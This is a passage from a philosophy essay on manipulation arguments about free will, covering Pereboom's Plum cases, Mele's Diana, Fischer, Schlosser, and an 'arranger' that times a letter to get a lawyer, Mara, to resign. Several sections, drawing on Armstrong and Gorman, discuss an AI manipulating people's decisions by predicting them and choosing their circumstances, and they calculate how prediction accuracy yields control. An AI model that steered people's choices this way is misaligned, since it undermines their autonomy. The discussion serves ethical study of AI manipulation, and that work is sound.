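Todd also uses Diana in an argument that doesn't rely on direct intuitions about responsibility. In his version, she wants Ernie to be torn between lying and telling the truth, to be free to do either, and to lie. She is relaxed as the moment approaches because she has arranged causes that guarantee the lie. Todd thinks she ought to be nervous if she has really left the choice to Ernie. He makes an exception for a planner with something like a crystal ball, whose knowledge comes from the future event itself and not from its causes. Todd aims the argument at compatibilists who say that determined people can do otherwise. Compatibilists who follow Frankfurt can agree that Ernie could not have told the truth and still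 blame him for lying.

### Reduced blame

Todd had earlier claimed that incompatibilists took on a heavier burden of proof than they need. As *Manipulation and mitigation* summarises it, they have to show only that manipulation reduces a person's responsibility, not that it removes it entirely.

Todd presents the argument using Pereboom's Case 2, which he regards as equivalent to Ernie's. He imagines a witness who sees Plum kill White, knows nothing of any neuroscientists, and rates Plum's blameworthiness at seven out of ten. The witness then learns that neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would kill White. Even a drop to six is enough for Todd's argument. If no relevant difference separates Plum from an ordinary murderer in a deterministic world, determinism must reduce the ordinary murderer's blameworthiness as well.

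A compatibilist might accept that and say that six is still a lot of blame. Todd then asks how determinism could reduce blame without removing it. One possible reason is that factors beyond people's control partly formed their characters. But if determinism is true, such factors formed their characters entirely, and Todd thinks this should leave no blame at all. Another possible reason is that people had no alternative, but if alternatives matter to responsibility, one would expect them to be necessary for it, not merely to increase it.

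Hannah Tierney replied that compatibilists can admit that manipulation makes a person less blameworthy. Compatibilism is the view that people can be blameworthy in a deterministic world, and it doesn't specify how blameworthy they are. Admitting that blameworthiness comes in degrees may even help compatibilists answer the original argument. A reader who feels uneasy about blaming Ernie could be noticing that he deserves less blame than usual, and mistaking this for the judgement that he deserves none.

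Compatibilists who reply this way still need to explain to Todd why Ernie deserves less blame. People commonly blame a wrongdoer less when doing right would have been unusually difficult, and difficulty comes in degrees. But Ernie has ideal self-control, so he doesn't have that excuse. If Diana's plan reduces his blame, ordinary people do not share his excuse, and the second premise is false. If determinism reduces it, everyone in a deterministic world deserves somewhat less blame than we tend to think. Some compatibilists may accept that, but it means giving up the idea that determinism would make no difference to what people deserve. In *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, Todd makes a related point about whether manipulators may blame the people they manipulate.

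### John and Mary

Fischer accepts the second premise and uses it against the first. In his story, John and Mary use contraception because they do not want a child. It fails, and they keep the baby, whom they name Ernie. The universe is deterministic, and thirty years later Ernie performs some act while meeting all the compatibilist conditions. Fischer is inclined to say that Ernie is responsible, and he is sure that the failed contraception is irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible.

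Fischer then changes the couple's state of mind one step at a time. First they want a baby. Then they have detailed wishes about what the child will be like. Next they have sex at a particular moment because they believe this will ensure that Ernie behaves in a certain way. Finally, they intend him to perform this very act thirty years later. Fischer sees no reason at any step to change his mind about Ernie. He says that what makes Ernie responsible is more "local", meaning that it concerns Ernie and his situation when he acts. If the parents' intentions are irrelevant, so are the goddess's.

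The series of changes overlooks that John and Mary would need extraordinary luck for their belief to be true, whereas Diana knows what will happen. Someone who thinks her power over the outcome excuses Ernie will not be persuaded by a couple who merely hope for the same result. Fischer's second story removes most of this difference. Mary spends the night at a fertility clinic where zygotes are scarce and a random number decides who receives one. She is selected, and a robot without a mind implants the zygote while she sleeps. Ernie grows up and acts as before. Fischer then replaces the robot with Diana, who has slipped into the clinic with detailed plans for Ernie and the knowledge to carry them out. He cannot see how this would make Ernie any less responsible.

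Fischer does not claim to have proved that Ernie is responsible. A reader who starts with Diana may decide that Ernie is unfree and extend that verdict to ordinary people, while one who starts with John and Mary may judge ordinary people free and extend that verdict to Ernie. Nothing in the zygote argument favours either starting point, and Fischer calls this a dialectical stalemate. He compares it to scepticism, where some people begin from the possibility that they are brains in vats and others from the fact that they have hands. Someone with independent reasons for being a compatibilist can therefore keep them. Schlosser thinks compatibilists can do better than a stalemate by rejecting the second premise, since this stops incompatibilists from saying that ordinary determined people are as badly off as Ernie.

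### Fitting the circumstances to the person

Diana creates a person to suit existing circumstances, whereas Mara's arranger picks circumstances to suit an existing person. In the version where Mara leaks a client's file, an incompatibilist could adapt the second premise to say that the way the news reached her that evening doesn't differ significantly from the way news reaches anyone in a deterministic universe. Mele's defence of the premise applies almost unchanged. In a twin universe, Mara hears the same news on the same evening by accident and leaks the file for the same reasons. She had no say in either universe over the timing, the past or the laws of nature.

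The first premise, though, would be weaker than Mele's in an argument that began with one arranged evening. Diana gave Ernie his whole make-up and planned everything he would ever do. Mara already had her own values when the arranger chose an evening, so readers will probably be less willing to excuse her.

Mickelson distinguishes luck in a person's constitution from luck in circumstances, which covers outside events that affect a person's act and that the person does not control. Diana decides what would otherwise be luck in Ernie's constitution, and the arranger decides what would otherwise be luck in Mara's circumstances. If nobody is free because nobody creates their own nature, then Mara was already unfree before the arranger intervened, and so is a colleague whose evenings nobody arranges.

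Schlosser's main objection to the second premise weakens the contrast between Diana and the arranger. Ernie will meet an enormous range of situations in thirty years, and no zygote could guarantee his conduct regardless of his surroundings. Diana therefore has to place it where everything he encounters will interact with his dispositions as she intends. Schlosser writes that person and circumstances "must be made for each other". He thinks this differs significantly from ordinary cases, in which no one matches the zygote and its surroundings to a plan. If the match is what takes away Ernie's freedom, it should not matter whether the planner worked on the person or on the circumstances.

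Schlosser tests this with a man, Eduard, who came into being and grew up without any help from Diana. She knows that in certain circumstances he will make a promise and break it, and she brings those circumstances about. Schlosser thinks Eduard is responsible if he would have been responsible had the same circumstances arisen by chance. He divides circumstances into three kinds. Formative circumstances, such as those of early childhood, shape people in ways they are clearly not responsible for. Transformative ones lead people to remake themselves in ways they are partly responsible for. Eliciting ones only bring out a person's existing character. Schlosser would not excuse Eduard even if Diana arranged every eliciting circumstance in his life. But if she also arranged all the formative and transformative ones so that he would act as she planned, Schlosser's intuition is that he would not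 be free or responsible.

By this test, Mara has no excuse if the news only leads her to act as the kind of lawyer she already is. Her resignation is harder to classify, because giving up the law to teach might change who she is, and Schlosser says that single transformative cases depend on their details. Schlosser would excuse her, as he excuses Ernie, in the version where the arranger has picked her teachers, books and friendships since childhood.

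Schlosser's argument is weakest where it moves from some circumstances to all of them. He counts Eduard's broken promise against him because the same circumstances could have come about by chance. But a whole life could come about by chance too, with the same teachers and the same books in the same order, and the person living it would have no more control over the formative parts than Mara has. The two lives would differ only in that someone planned Mara's. Robyn Repko Waller, who also rejects the second premise, appeals directly to Diana's intentions. Schlosser relies mainly on the match between person and circumstances, but an unplanned life can contain the same match, so he too must explain why it matters that somebody intended it.

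## Choosing circumstances with the outcome known

The table compares Plum's neuroscientists in Pereboom's first case, Diana in the version where she plans everything Ernie does, and the arranger that picks an evening for Mara's letter. Each plans another person's act and relies on knowing what that person will do, but they differ in how they turn that knowledge into control.

| Feature | Plum's neuroscientists | Diana | Mara's arranger |
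|---|---|---|---|
| Direct change to the mind | Yes, through his brain | None to an existing mind, but she makes the cell it grows from | None |
| Timing | Just before he deliberates | Thirty years before the act | The evening of the decision |
| Foreknowledge | How he will decide once they press the button | Everything he will do | What she would do on each of 100 evenings |
| Aim at a particular act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
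| Secrecy | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a statement of the plan comes with the letter |
| Share of the life affected | One stretch of reasoning | All of it | One decision, or far more if the arranger has picked her situations since childhood |

All three normally work in secret, but secrecy may not be essential. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* defends the view that manipulation need not hide anything, because open examples are easy to find. A man who sulks openly until his wife cancels her trip is manipulating her, and she may well know it. So telling Mara about the plan would not settle whether the arranger manipulates her.

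According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, philosophers of free will typically use "manipulation" to mean the radical programming or reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states by some extraordinary method. The arranger does nothing like that to Mara in the basic story. But the button in Case 1 doesn't really fit the description either, because it only strengthens a tendency that Plum already has.

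The biggest difference between Diana and the arranger seems to be how much of a life each affects. But De Marco and Cyr (2024) point out in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* that the case would be much the same if Diana wanted Ernie to perform one act and had no attitude to anything else he did. Her plan would then be as narrow as the arranger's, although she would still have made Ernie himself.

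Foreknowledge matters more to the arranger than to the neuroscientists or Diana. Even without knowing what would follow, the neuroscientists would have altered Plum's brain by pressing the button, and Diana would have made Ernie's zygote. An arranger that knew nothing about Mara would only be delivering a letter. Its power over her comes entirely from knowing what she would do and using that knowledge to choose the evening.

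### Petrov's breakfast

Knowing what someone will do is different from acting on the knowledge, and Armstrong and Gorman (2020), in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, use a real decision to separate them. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw early-warning satellites report five nuclear missiles on their way to the Soviet Union. He disobeyed orders and did not pass the report on, and so may have prevented a nuclear war. Armstrong and Gorman ask whether he had free will in each of six scenarios:

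1. The incident happens as it really did.
2. The incident is still going on, and Petrov has not decided yet.
3. The incident is over, but we do not yet know what he decided.
4. We know that he would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge.
5. Someone gave him the porridge deliberately, in order to determine his decision.
6. A man with a gun forced him not to pass on the report.

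(They admit to having no idea what Petrov really ate.)

Finding out what Petrov decided cannot change whether he decided freely, and it should not matter whether the decision is past or future. Armstrong and Gorman therefore treat the real incident, the unfinished one and the one with an unknown outcome the same way. Learning about the porridge is more unsettling, because the porridge is a specific cause that has nothing to do with missiles. But it would have affected Petrov just as much if nobody had found out about it.

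Petrov eats the same breakfast and makes the same decision whether or not somebody serves him the porridge on purpose. Something had to determine what he ate, and even if he chose it himself, he chose from what was available that morning. Armstrong and Gorman ask why the purpose should matter, but they have no theory that answers the question. They still classify the planned breakfast as manipulation and the gunman's threat as coercion, and they want AI systems to avoid both.

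Porridge is not a reason for or against reporting a missile launch, so in one respect Petrov is closer to Plum than to Mara. The letter gives Mara something to think about. But something must also distinguish her five suitable evenings from the other 95. If it is a new fact, such as a case that has made her doubt the law, the arranger is choosing a time when she will have good reason to listen. If it is a bad night's sleep, it may affect her much as the porridge affects Petrov. An arranger can exploit such influences without producing them.

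Armstrong and Gorman think we have to accept that an AI will probably know in advance what we would decide in certain circumstances, that it will know how to influence the decision, and that it will often have to influence it, because whatever it does will have some effect. For example, an AI butler must either serve Petrov breakfast or let him go hungry, and either choice has consequences. Armstrong and Gorman think it would be foolish to keep the AI ignorant. They instead propose a form of indifference, in which the AI may know how its acts affect our decisions but must not take that effect into account when choosing what to do. They add that this indifference still needs an exact definition.

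An indifferent AI with a letter for Mara would deliver it on whichever evening was most convenient. If that was one of the five suitable evenings, the AI would know that she was about to resign, but by Armstrong and Gorman's standard it would not have manipulated her. Her evening would still be exactly like the one the arranger planned. The proposal therefore restricts an AI's reasons for acting and does not settle whether Mara acts freely. Following it would normally return the chance of her resigning to about one in twenty. Even that depends on the missing definition, since an AI that delivered post whenever Mara was most relaxed might favour the suitable evenings without aiming at them.

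Readers raised several objections in the comments. One doubted that knowing the outcome could be so innocent. If you give a child what looks like a water gun but fires a deadly chemical, you are to blame for the deaths, even though the child freely pulls the trigger. The better you can foresee a death, the closer your offence comes to murder. This example concerns the supplier's guilt and doesn't directly apply to Mara's freedom, since the child doesn't know what the gun fires, while nobody has misled Mara about what resigning means. But it does count against indifference as a complete rule for AI. A butler that serves Petrov eggs because he likes them, knowing they will lead to a nuclear war, hasn't manipulated anyone but has done something terrible.

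Another reader thought that deliberately serving the porridge was exactly what a well-designed AI should do, since we already pay teachers, psychotherapists and fitness instructors to change us for the better. The reply was that some people value not being manipulated, at least to some extent, though saving the world is a clear case where manipulation does good. In scenarios from a further comment, Petrov thinks of himself as a nihilist who wants as many people as possible to die. A clairvoyant first tries to persuade him in a conversation whose rules allow appeals to his feelings about imaginary cases but not insults meant to shame him. If Petrov refuses to listen, the clairvoyant can either change his breakfast or respect his choice and let the war happen.

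Another reader, looking for a better definition, suggested that an AI manipulates people when it steers them to the same act whatever they originally wanted. If you ask it to help you choose shoes and would have ended up with blue ones regardless of your taste, it has probably manipulated you. But a shop assistant who truthfully tells you that only blue shoes are in stock has the same effect. Someone else objected that a skilled manipulator could also distort your idea of what you would otherwise have chosen.

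If Mara had loved the law more, fewer evenings would have suited the arranger, but it could still have picked one of those. Her preference would have changed the outcome only if it had left no suitable evening. So under this definition, the more situations an arranger can choose from, the less the outcome depends on what the person wanted at the start.

One comment proposed openness instead of indifference. The butler could use what it knew as long as it told Petrov how breakfast would affect him, so that he could resist the effect if he disliked it. The commenter conceded that there are limits to what an AI far more intelligent than people could explain to them. Openness also need not make the outcome less certain, as the third version of Mara's story showed.

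### Perfect prediction

The manipulators in these stories know the outcome for certain. In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias (2023) argue that no agent inside a universe like ours could know what Diana knows, even if determinism is true.

The speed of light limits what a predictor can know in advance. Suppose she wants to know at time t₀ what will happen at a later time t₁. Anything within the distance c(t₁ − t₀), where c is the speed of light, could affect what happens, so to be certain she has to know everything going on within that distance at t₀. But information can't travel faster than light either, so she has not yet received it from most of that region. She can't work out the missing part from older information, because she would need to know an even larger region at the earlier time. Deery and Nahmias call this the light-cone limit, after the cone-shaped region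 on a space-time diagram that contains everything able to influence a given event.

They illustrate it with a chain of 5,000 dominoes that takes 500 seconds to fall and ends at the switch of a "Happy New Year" sign. Radiation from a solar flare leaves the sun just as you push the first domino, arrives 500 seconds later, and disables the switch. Nothing you could have learned on Earth when you pushed the domino would have warned you.

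Diana plans thirty years ahead, so the sphere has a radius of thirty light-years. In Deery and Nahmias's version of her story, she makes a zygote that is supposed to grow into Manny, who will find a wallet in the street and steal $100. Suppose aliens thirty light-years away send a message to Earth as she makes the zygote. It arrives shortly before Manny would have found the wallet, and he stays at home to watch the news. Diana also has to know what would have happened if she had made a different zygote, and the same limit applies to that.

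Deery and Nahmias conclude that manipulation arguments show, at most, that nobody is free in certain deterministic worlds whose laws differ from ours. An incompatibilist could place Diana outside the universe or have her create it. Deery and Nahmias reply that the argument would then depend on a god as well as determinism, and that the god might herself threaten freedom. They also doubt that our intuitions about physically impossible manipulators are good evidence, because we learned what manipulation is from people who could not do what these manipulators do.

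However, the light-cone limit restricts only what a planner can know. If determinism is true, the state of the world before Manny's birth still entails that he steals the money, even if no one could have predicted it. Pereboom says that his cases are meant to make this easier to see, and a story can do that without being physically possible. Deery and Nahmias think that such stories distort determinism by adding a power over the future that determinism does not provide. Which side is right seems to depend on whether readers excuse Ernie because of the planner or because of determinism, which is the question Kearns asked.

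De Marco and Cyr reject the demand for perfect prediction. People predict imperfectly, yet they form and carry out long-term intentions, and they control and manipulate one another without knowing exactly what the other person will do. In their survey, De Marco and Cyr also mention indeterministic versions, such as Kearns's, in which there is a small risk that the victim will be incapacitated. If the victim still has an excuse in these versions, the planner doesn't need to be certain. Deery and Nahmias answer that the planner in these versions can still know that there are only two possible outcomes, and that the light-cone limit rules out this knowledge too.

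The two sides also disagree about what ordinary people think. Deery and Nahmias cite experiments as evidence that people are less inclined to excuse someone when the supposed manipulator lacks this sort of control. De Marco and Cyr reply that one set of experiments found only a small difference in blame between intended and accidental results. Another compared a businessman whom a drug had made desperate to kill with one who killed to avoid being scalded after a nut fell into his coffee. The two cases differ in more than whether anyone planned the death, so the experiment cannot show which difference people were responding to.

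De Marco and Cyr describe a manipulator who can hardly predict the result of what he does. A beginner in neurosurgery tries to turn a kind woman, Nelida, into a killer, and he succeeds by pure luck. She wakes up, reflects on her new values and kills her neighbour. When he tries again on other people, most of them die on the operating table. De Marco and Cyr expect that anyone who would excuse an expert's victim will excuse Nelida too. If so, the reliability of the method is not what excuses her. Reliability could still matter in Mara's case, because the surgeon replaced Nelida's values, which may excuse her however little he knew, whereas someone who posts Mara's letter and gets the result he wanted by luck has done nothing to her beyond sending it.

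The light-cone limit is a much smaller problem for the arranger than for Diana. Deery and Nahmias accept that the Earth is a relatively closed system and that a well-informed predictor might succeed over short periods. If Mara decides an hour after the letter comes, the relevant sphere has a radius of about 1.1 billion kilometres, and hardly anything in it beyond her own city is likely to affect her. The arranger also doesn't need to know months in advance which evenings will suit. It can predict each evening what she would do if the letter came then, and deliver it as soon as it predicts that she would resign.

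The arranger also does more than predict. Deery and Nahmias note that Pereboom and Mele see no comparable threat in someone who predicts an act without intervening, as Black does in Frankfurt's example. Black's presence makes no difference to what Jones does, but Mara would probably still be a lawyer if the arranger had left the delivery to chance.

### How much control selection gives

Some invented figures show how far an imperfect predictor could control Mara. Five evenings in every 100 suit the arranger, so a letter sent at random succeeds 5% of the time. Now suppose that a predictor is right 90% of the time about suitable evenings and 90% of the time about unsuitable ones. Over 100 evenings it will flag, on average, 4.5 of the 5 suitable evenings and, by mistake, 9.5 of the other 95. Mara would resign on 4.5 of the 14 flagged evenings, or about 32%. In general, if b is the share of evenings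 that suit and a is the predictor's accuracy, the chance of success on a flagged evening is

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)].

A predictor that is right 99% of the time succeeds on about 84% of the evenings it flags, and a perfect one always succeeds.

The arranger also needs at least one evening to be suitable. If each evening independently has a 5% chance of being suitable, the chance that at least one of n evenings is suitable is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% for 10 evenings and 99.4% for 100. The next table combines the two calculations. It assumes that the arranger sends the letter only on the first evening its predictor flags, and doesn't send it if the predictor flags none. It also assumes that the predictor's mistakes are independent across evenings.

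| How the arranger picks the evening | Success on the evening it picks | Success with 10 evenings available | Success with 100 evenings available |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Predictor right 90% of the time | 32% | 25% | 32% |
| Predictor right 99% of the time | 84% | 38% | 84% |
| Perfect predictor | 100% | 40% | 99.4% |

With only ten evenings to choose from, a perfect predictor does barely better than one that is right 99% of the time, because often none of the ten would lead to the desired outcome. Success depends almost entirely on the predictor's accuracy when there are a hundred. Controlling someone by selecting their circumstances therefore requires both a good predictor and many situations to choose from.

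These figures support De Marco and Cyr's view that control does not require perfection. Even the 90% predictor makes Mara's resignation more than six times as likely as chance would. The figures also raise a problem for Deery and Nahmias's suggestion that a person might be free partly because nobody could predict her decisions perfectly. On that view, Mara could be free when the arranger has an 84% chance of success on the evening it picks and unfree when it has a 100% chance, even though she might read the same letter on the same evening and reason in the same way.

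A high chance of success does not by itself show that a planner has taken anything from the victim. In an example of Mele's that De Marco and Cyr discuss, Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. Once a day, a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him an urge to eat one, of a kind he often has anyway and can always resist. He gives in about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge came from the manipulator or arose in the normal way. If the days are independent, Carl has a 99.4% chance of giving in at least once in 100 days, and the manipulator doesn't need to predict anything. Mara's arranger cannot keep sending the same letter until it works, but prediction gives it a high chance of success with one letter.

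The neuroscientists can operate on Plum's brain to make him more selfish than he would otherwise have been, but an arranger that works with a single letter can only get Mara to do what she would already do on some available evening. If there is no evening on which she would resign, even a perfect predictor can't help the arranger make her resign. Acts that she would rarely perform are also harder to secure. If she would leak a client's file in only one situation in 1,000, she would leak it in just 9% of the situations flagged by a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The arranger would need about 4,600 independent situations to have a 99% chance that she would leak the file in at least one of them. A superintelligence that could vary the sender, the wording and the evening might have that many, but its predictions would have to be far more accurate than 99% to tell which one to use.

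Existing AI systems predict individuals much less well than this. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict the same person's answers in 19 new studies. Its accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. A model can therefore be accurate while using very little about the individual, just as someone who always predicted that Mara would stay a lawyer would be right on 95 evenings out of 100. Training on human behaviour helps. Chiron, the model in Ye, Huo and colleagues' *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), reached a mean accuracy of 0.504 across 29 kinds of behaviour, against 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. Changes of mind seem especially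 hard to predict. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people and had models predict their answers about new situations. The best model was right 68.61% of the time, while the participants matched their own earlier answers 85.66% of the time two weeks later. Mara's arranger most needs to know whether a view will change at all, and on health care GPT-4o was right about that only 49.36% of the time, though it predicted the direction of a change with 88.89% accuracy.

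## Whether the manipulated person is responsible after all

Both manipulation arguments begin with the judgement that the victim is not responsible. Philosophers who give the hard-line reply reject that judgement. They usually accept that manipulated people do not differ in any relevant way from ordinary determined people. But they hold that ordinary determined people can be responsible, and conclude that manipulated people who meet the same conditions can be too.

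Many compatibilists have lost faith in soft-line replies. Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, quotes McKenna's complaint that whenever a compatibilist finds a difference, "a crafty incompatibilist can simply alter her manipulation case". Philosophers still propose new differences, though. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, argues that the neuroscientists in Case 1 mask Plum's ability to decide on the basis of reasons. They stop him from exercising the ability without removing it, as foam packing stops a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Turyn also argues that masks often excuse people in everyday life. A paramedic handcuffed to a streetlight is not to blame for failing to save a dying man, unless he handcuffed himself to avoid helping. Determinism is not a mask, so Turyn thinks it gives Plum no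 such excuse in Case 4. But Turyn draws the line between Case 1 and Case 2, which leaves open what to say about a Plum whom the neuroscientists programmed at the start of his life. If nothing else excuses that Plum, the compatibilist has to take the hard line about him.

### Frankfurt on the origin of motives

Frankfurt stated the hard line plainly in 2002. He wrote that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and that this person would then be morally responsible for the choices that character led to. He argued that all of us are formed "by circumstances over which we have no control", and he thought it irrelevant whether those circumstances are natural forces or another person's designs. This fits his account of acting freely, which concerns only whether a person wants to be moved by the desire that moves her.

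Andrew Khoury, whom Moore also quotes, turns the thought into a short argument. Compatibilists believe that some deterministic process, D, is enough to make a person responsible. A manipulator could presumably start D. If D is enough for responsibility, it is enough no matter who or what started it, so a manipulated person can be responsible.

Compatibilists can avoid this argument by describing D carefully. Those who think that a free act must not carry out another agent's plan will say that no manipulator could bring about D, because D includes the absence of such a plan. Those who think that people must acquire their values in a certain way can likewise deny that the neuroscientists brought about D in Beth's case. This is harder to deny in Ernie's case, because Diana gave him a whole life in which to acquire his values.

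Frankfurt's view is hardest to accept in a case like Nelida's. The beginner in neurosurgery turned her from a kind woman into a killer, and on this view she is to blame for the murder even though she had a killer's values only because of the operation. Some hard-liners try to make such verdicts easier to accept by describing people shaped by misfortune. As a child, for example, Ann watched helplessly as one of her parents slowly died of cancer. The experience formed her adult character, yet we hold her responsible for that character. Ann had no more control over her parent's illness than Plum had over the neuroscientists, but she presumably had years to think about the sort of person she was becoming. Her case therefore supports blaming Ernie, or Plum in Case 2, more than it supports blaming Nelida.

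### McKenna and Pereboom

McKenna begins with Case 4, where Plum has had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and he describes this Plum more fully than Pereboom does. Plum could feel remorse, ambivalence or pride about killing White, and he went through the same moral development as any other healthy adult. McKenna thinks that an open-minded inquirer, who has not yet decided whether determinism rules out responsibility, should not be sure that Plum is blameless. If no relevant difference separates each case from the next, the inquirer should carry this indecision back through Cases 3 and 2 to Case 1, where Plum's brain has just been altered. McKenna doesn't need to show that Plum is responsible in Case 1, only to stop Pereboom from taking it as settled that he is not.

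Pereboom replied in 2008 that people can be undecided about Case 4 in different ways. A confident agnostic thinks the question will stay open whatever else we consider. A neutral inquirer doesn't know the answer yet but is willing to be persuaded. Pereboom thinks an open-minded person should be a neutral inquirer, and that Case 1 could persuade one. He agrees with Spinoza that people think themselves free because they are unaware of what causes their decisions. Those causes are easy to overlook in Case 4 but not in Case 1, where neuroscientists manipulate Plum. He also objects to dwelling only on Plum's inner life. He says readers should consider the manipulation too, and that a compatibilist who tells them to ignore it is assuming what he has to prove.

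Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose an inquirer has a 50% credence that determined people can be responsible, and then finds that she wants to excuse Plum in Case 1. Suppose also that she was 90% likely to react this way if determined people can't be responsible, and 30% likely if they can. Her credence should then fall to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. But perhaps something about neuroscientists and buttons makes people want to excuse Plum whether or not he is responsible. If the 30% should therefore be 80%, her credence falls only to 47%, and she should remain about as undecided as before.

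Pereboom is therefore right that being undecided about Case 4 does not cancel the evidence from Case 1. But McKenna is right that this evidence might be weak, and that someone who accepts that the cases are alike cannot treat Case 1 as settled while leaving Case 4 open. Neither has refuted the other. Hard-liners accept that many readers will still want to excuse Plum in Case 1, but they and Pereboom still disagree about how far to trust that reaction.

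### The manipulated person's point of view

Sofia Jeppsson likes McKenna's strategy, but it did not work on her. When she reasoned back from Case 4 to Case 2, she still felt strongly that Plum could not be responsible, because he was only following his program. Yet she didn't feel this about some programmed characters in science fiction. The Hologram Doctor in the television series *Star Trek: Voyager* knows that he is a computer program. After saving a man's life, he worries that he might deserve no praise, because he only did what his program made him do. His friend Kes tells him that he was still the one who saved the man, and that he learns from experience as other doctors do. Jeppsson finds this convincing and thinks the Doctor is responsible for what he does.

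She suspects that the difference comes from how we meet these characters. Pereboom's brief description makes Plum seem like a complicated vending machine, where the scientists' program and the right circumstances go in and a murder comes out. Viewers of the series see the Doctor's choices from his point of view and think about his reasons.

Pereboom could answer that viewers have merely forgotten about the program, so Jeppsson argues that they are right to set it aside. Suppose Plum in Case 2 is White's only heir, needs money badly, and knows that neuroscientists programmed him, but not what they programmed him to do. This knowledge does not help him decide. If he concludes that his choice is a sham and does nothing, he has still chosen to let White live, and that choice results from the program as much as any other would. He has to weigh the money against the wrongness of murder, as he would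 if nobody had programmed him. Jeppsson thinks that when we hold people responsible we should look at their situation as they do, so we have reason to disregard the manipulation if Plum does.

This last step is doubtful. A fact can be useless to someone making a decision and still affect how much blame they deserve for it. For example, a child's age gives her no reason to lie or to tell the truth, but we blame a six-year-old less than an adult for the same lie. Jeppsson herself also points out that the engineer who wrote the Doctor's program didn't foresee or intend the particular things he would do, whereas the neuroscientists intended Plum to commit murder. So the Doctor's case shows that we can hold someone responsible for following a program, but not that we would do so if the programmer had planned the act.

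The argument also applies less well to people whose characters somebody is about to change. Jeppsson imagines that Plum is kind and learns that scientists will make him ruthlessly selfish for a day. He has every reason to take this into account, and might ask a friend to lock him up until the day is over. He would be treating his future self almost as another person. If Nelida had known about her operation in advance, she could have reasoned the same way.

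Moore argues against the hard line with a case in which a mad scientist first controls only Plum's arm. The scientist makes the arm shoot White although Plum has no wish to kill her, and hard-liners agree that Plum is not responsible. The scientist then intervenes further back in the chain of causes, one step at a time, until he is manipulating Plum's brain. Moore finds it intuitive that Plum is still not responsible.

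But hard-liners can say where responsibility begins. When the scientist moves the arm, Plum does not act, and when the scientist interferes with the nerves leading to it, Plum decides nothing. Responsibility becomes possible only when the scientist's influence comes early enough for Plum to deliberate and choose for himself. The series could also continue past the brain, to what Plum sees and hears. If every step back preserved his excuse, a man whose friend persuaded him with a true story would have the same excuse as a man whose arm a scientist moved. Incompatibilists can accept this for a deterministic world, since they think nobody there is responsible. Someone who has not taken a side is more likely to conclude that one of the steps made a difference.

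### Why people excuse manipulated agents

If people excuse Plum because of something in the manipulation that determinism alone lacks, their reaction to Case 1 is little evidence about determinism. Psychologists and philosophers have tried to find out what people are reacting to by changing one part of a story at a time.

Murray and Lombrozo's *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (2017) reports seven experiments, each with 480 people in the United States recruited online. Each participant read one version of one of six stories, in which one person, animal or thing causes another to bring about a death. In one story, something falls from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee, and he jumps up, knocks over the table and kills another man. Participants rated how far they agreed that the businessman was morally responsible, acted of his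 own free will, deserved blame and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged these ratings into one score from 1 to 7.

The next table gives the scores for versions in which the person who directly causes the death intends it. It uses the businessman's story to describe each change, but the scores are averages over all six stories.

| Experiment | First version | Score | Second version | Score |
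|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pigeon drops a nut by accident | 5.74 | A tourist plans the death and drops a drug that makes the businessman want to kill | 3.52 |
| 5 | The tourist drops a nut, foreseeing that the businessman will jump up | 5.83 | The tourist drops the nut to make him jump up | 5.47 |
| 6 | The tourist foresees the death but wants only to fluster the businessman | 5.44 | The tourist wants Cedric dead | 4.87 |
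| 7 | The tourist plans the death and uses a nut | 5.42 | The tourist plans the death and uses the drug | 3.63 |

In the remaining experiments, the businessman's score did not differ significantly depending on whether the first cause was a human being, whether the tourist dropped the nut on purpose, or whether he foresaw that the businessman would jump up. If anything, foresight raised the score slightly. Murray and Lombrozo also cite work by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, who found that people distinguish between someone whose behaviour can be predicted perfectly and someone whom another agent manipulates.

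De Marco and Cyr object that two of the stories compared in Experiment 1 differ in more than the planner's intention, since the drug also changes what the businessman wants. Experiment 6 avoids this problem because the nut, the coffee and the businessman stay the same and only the tourist's aim changes. But the problem returns in Experiment 7. Murray and Lombrozo attribute the lower score there to the drug bypassing the businessman's normal reasoning, but the drug also gives him a murderous desire that he did not have before.

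The effect in Experiment 6 is also fairly small. Experiments 6 and 7 both include the version in which the tourist plans the death and uses a nut, but the businessman scored 4.87 in one and 5.42 in the other. That difference of 0.55 points between two groups who read the same version is almost as large as the 0.57 points that Murray and Lombrozo attribute to the tourist's aim. They also found that the businessman's intentions could lower the tourist's score, although the businessman had no influence on the tourist. So some of the apparent effect of manipulation may arise whenever two people intend things in the same chain of events. The experiments with bypassing were the only ones in which the planner lowered the victim's score significantly more than the victim lowered the planner's.

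Murray and Lombrozo conclude that ordinary judgements do not support both premises of a manipulation argument at once. The average score fell below the midpoint only when the planner bypassed the killer's reasoning, and determinism alone does not bypass anyone's reasoning. This result favours a soft-line reply to Case 1. It also somewhat supports the hard line in other cases, because people still tended to hold the businessman responsible when the tourist had planned everything but used only a nut.

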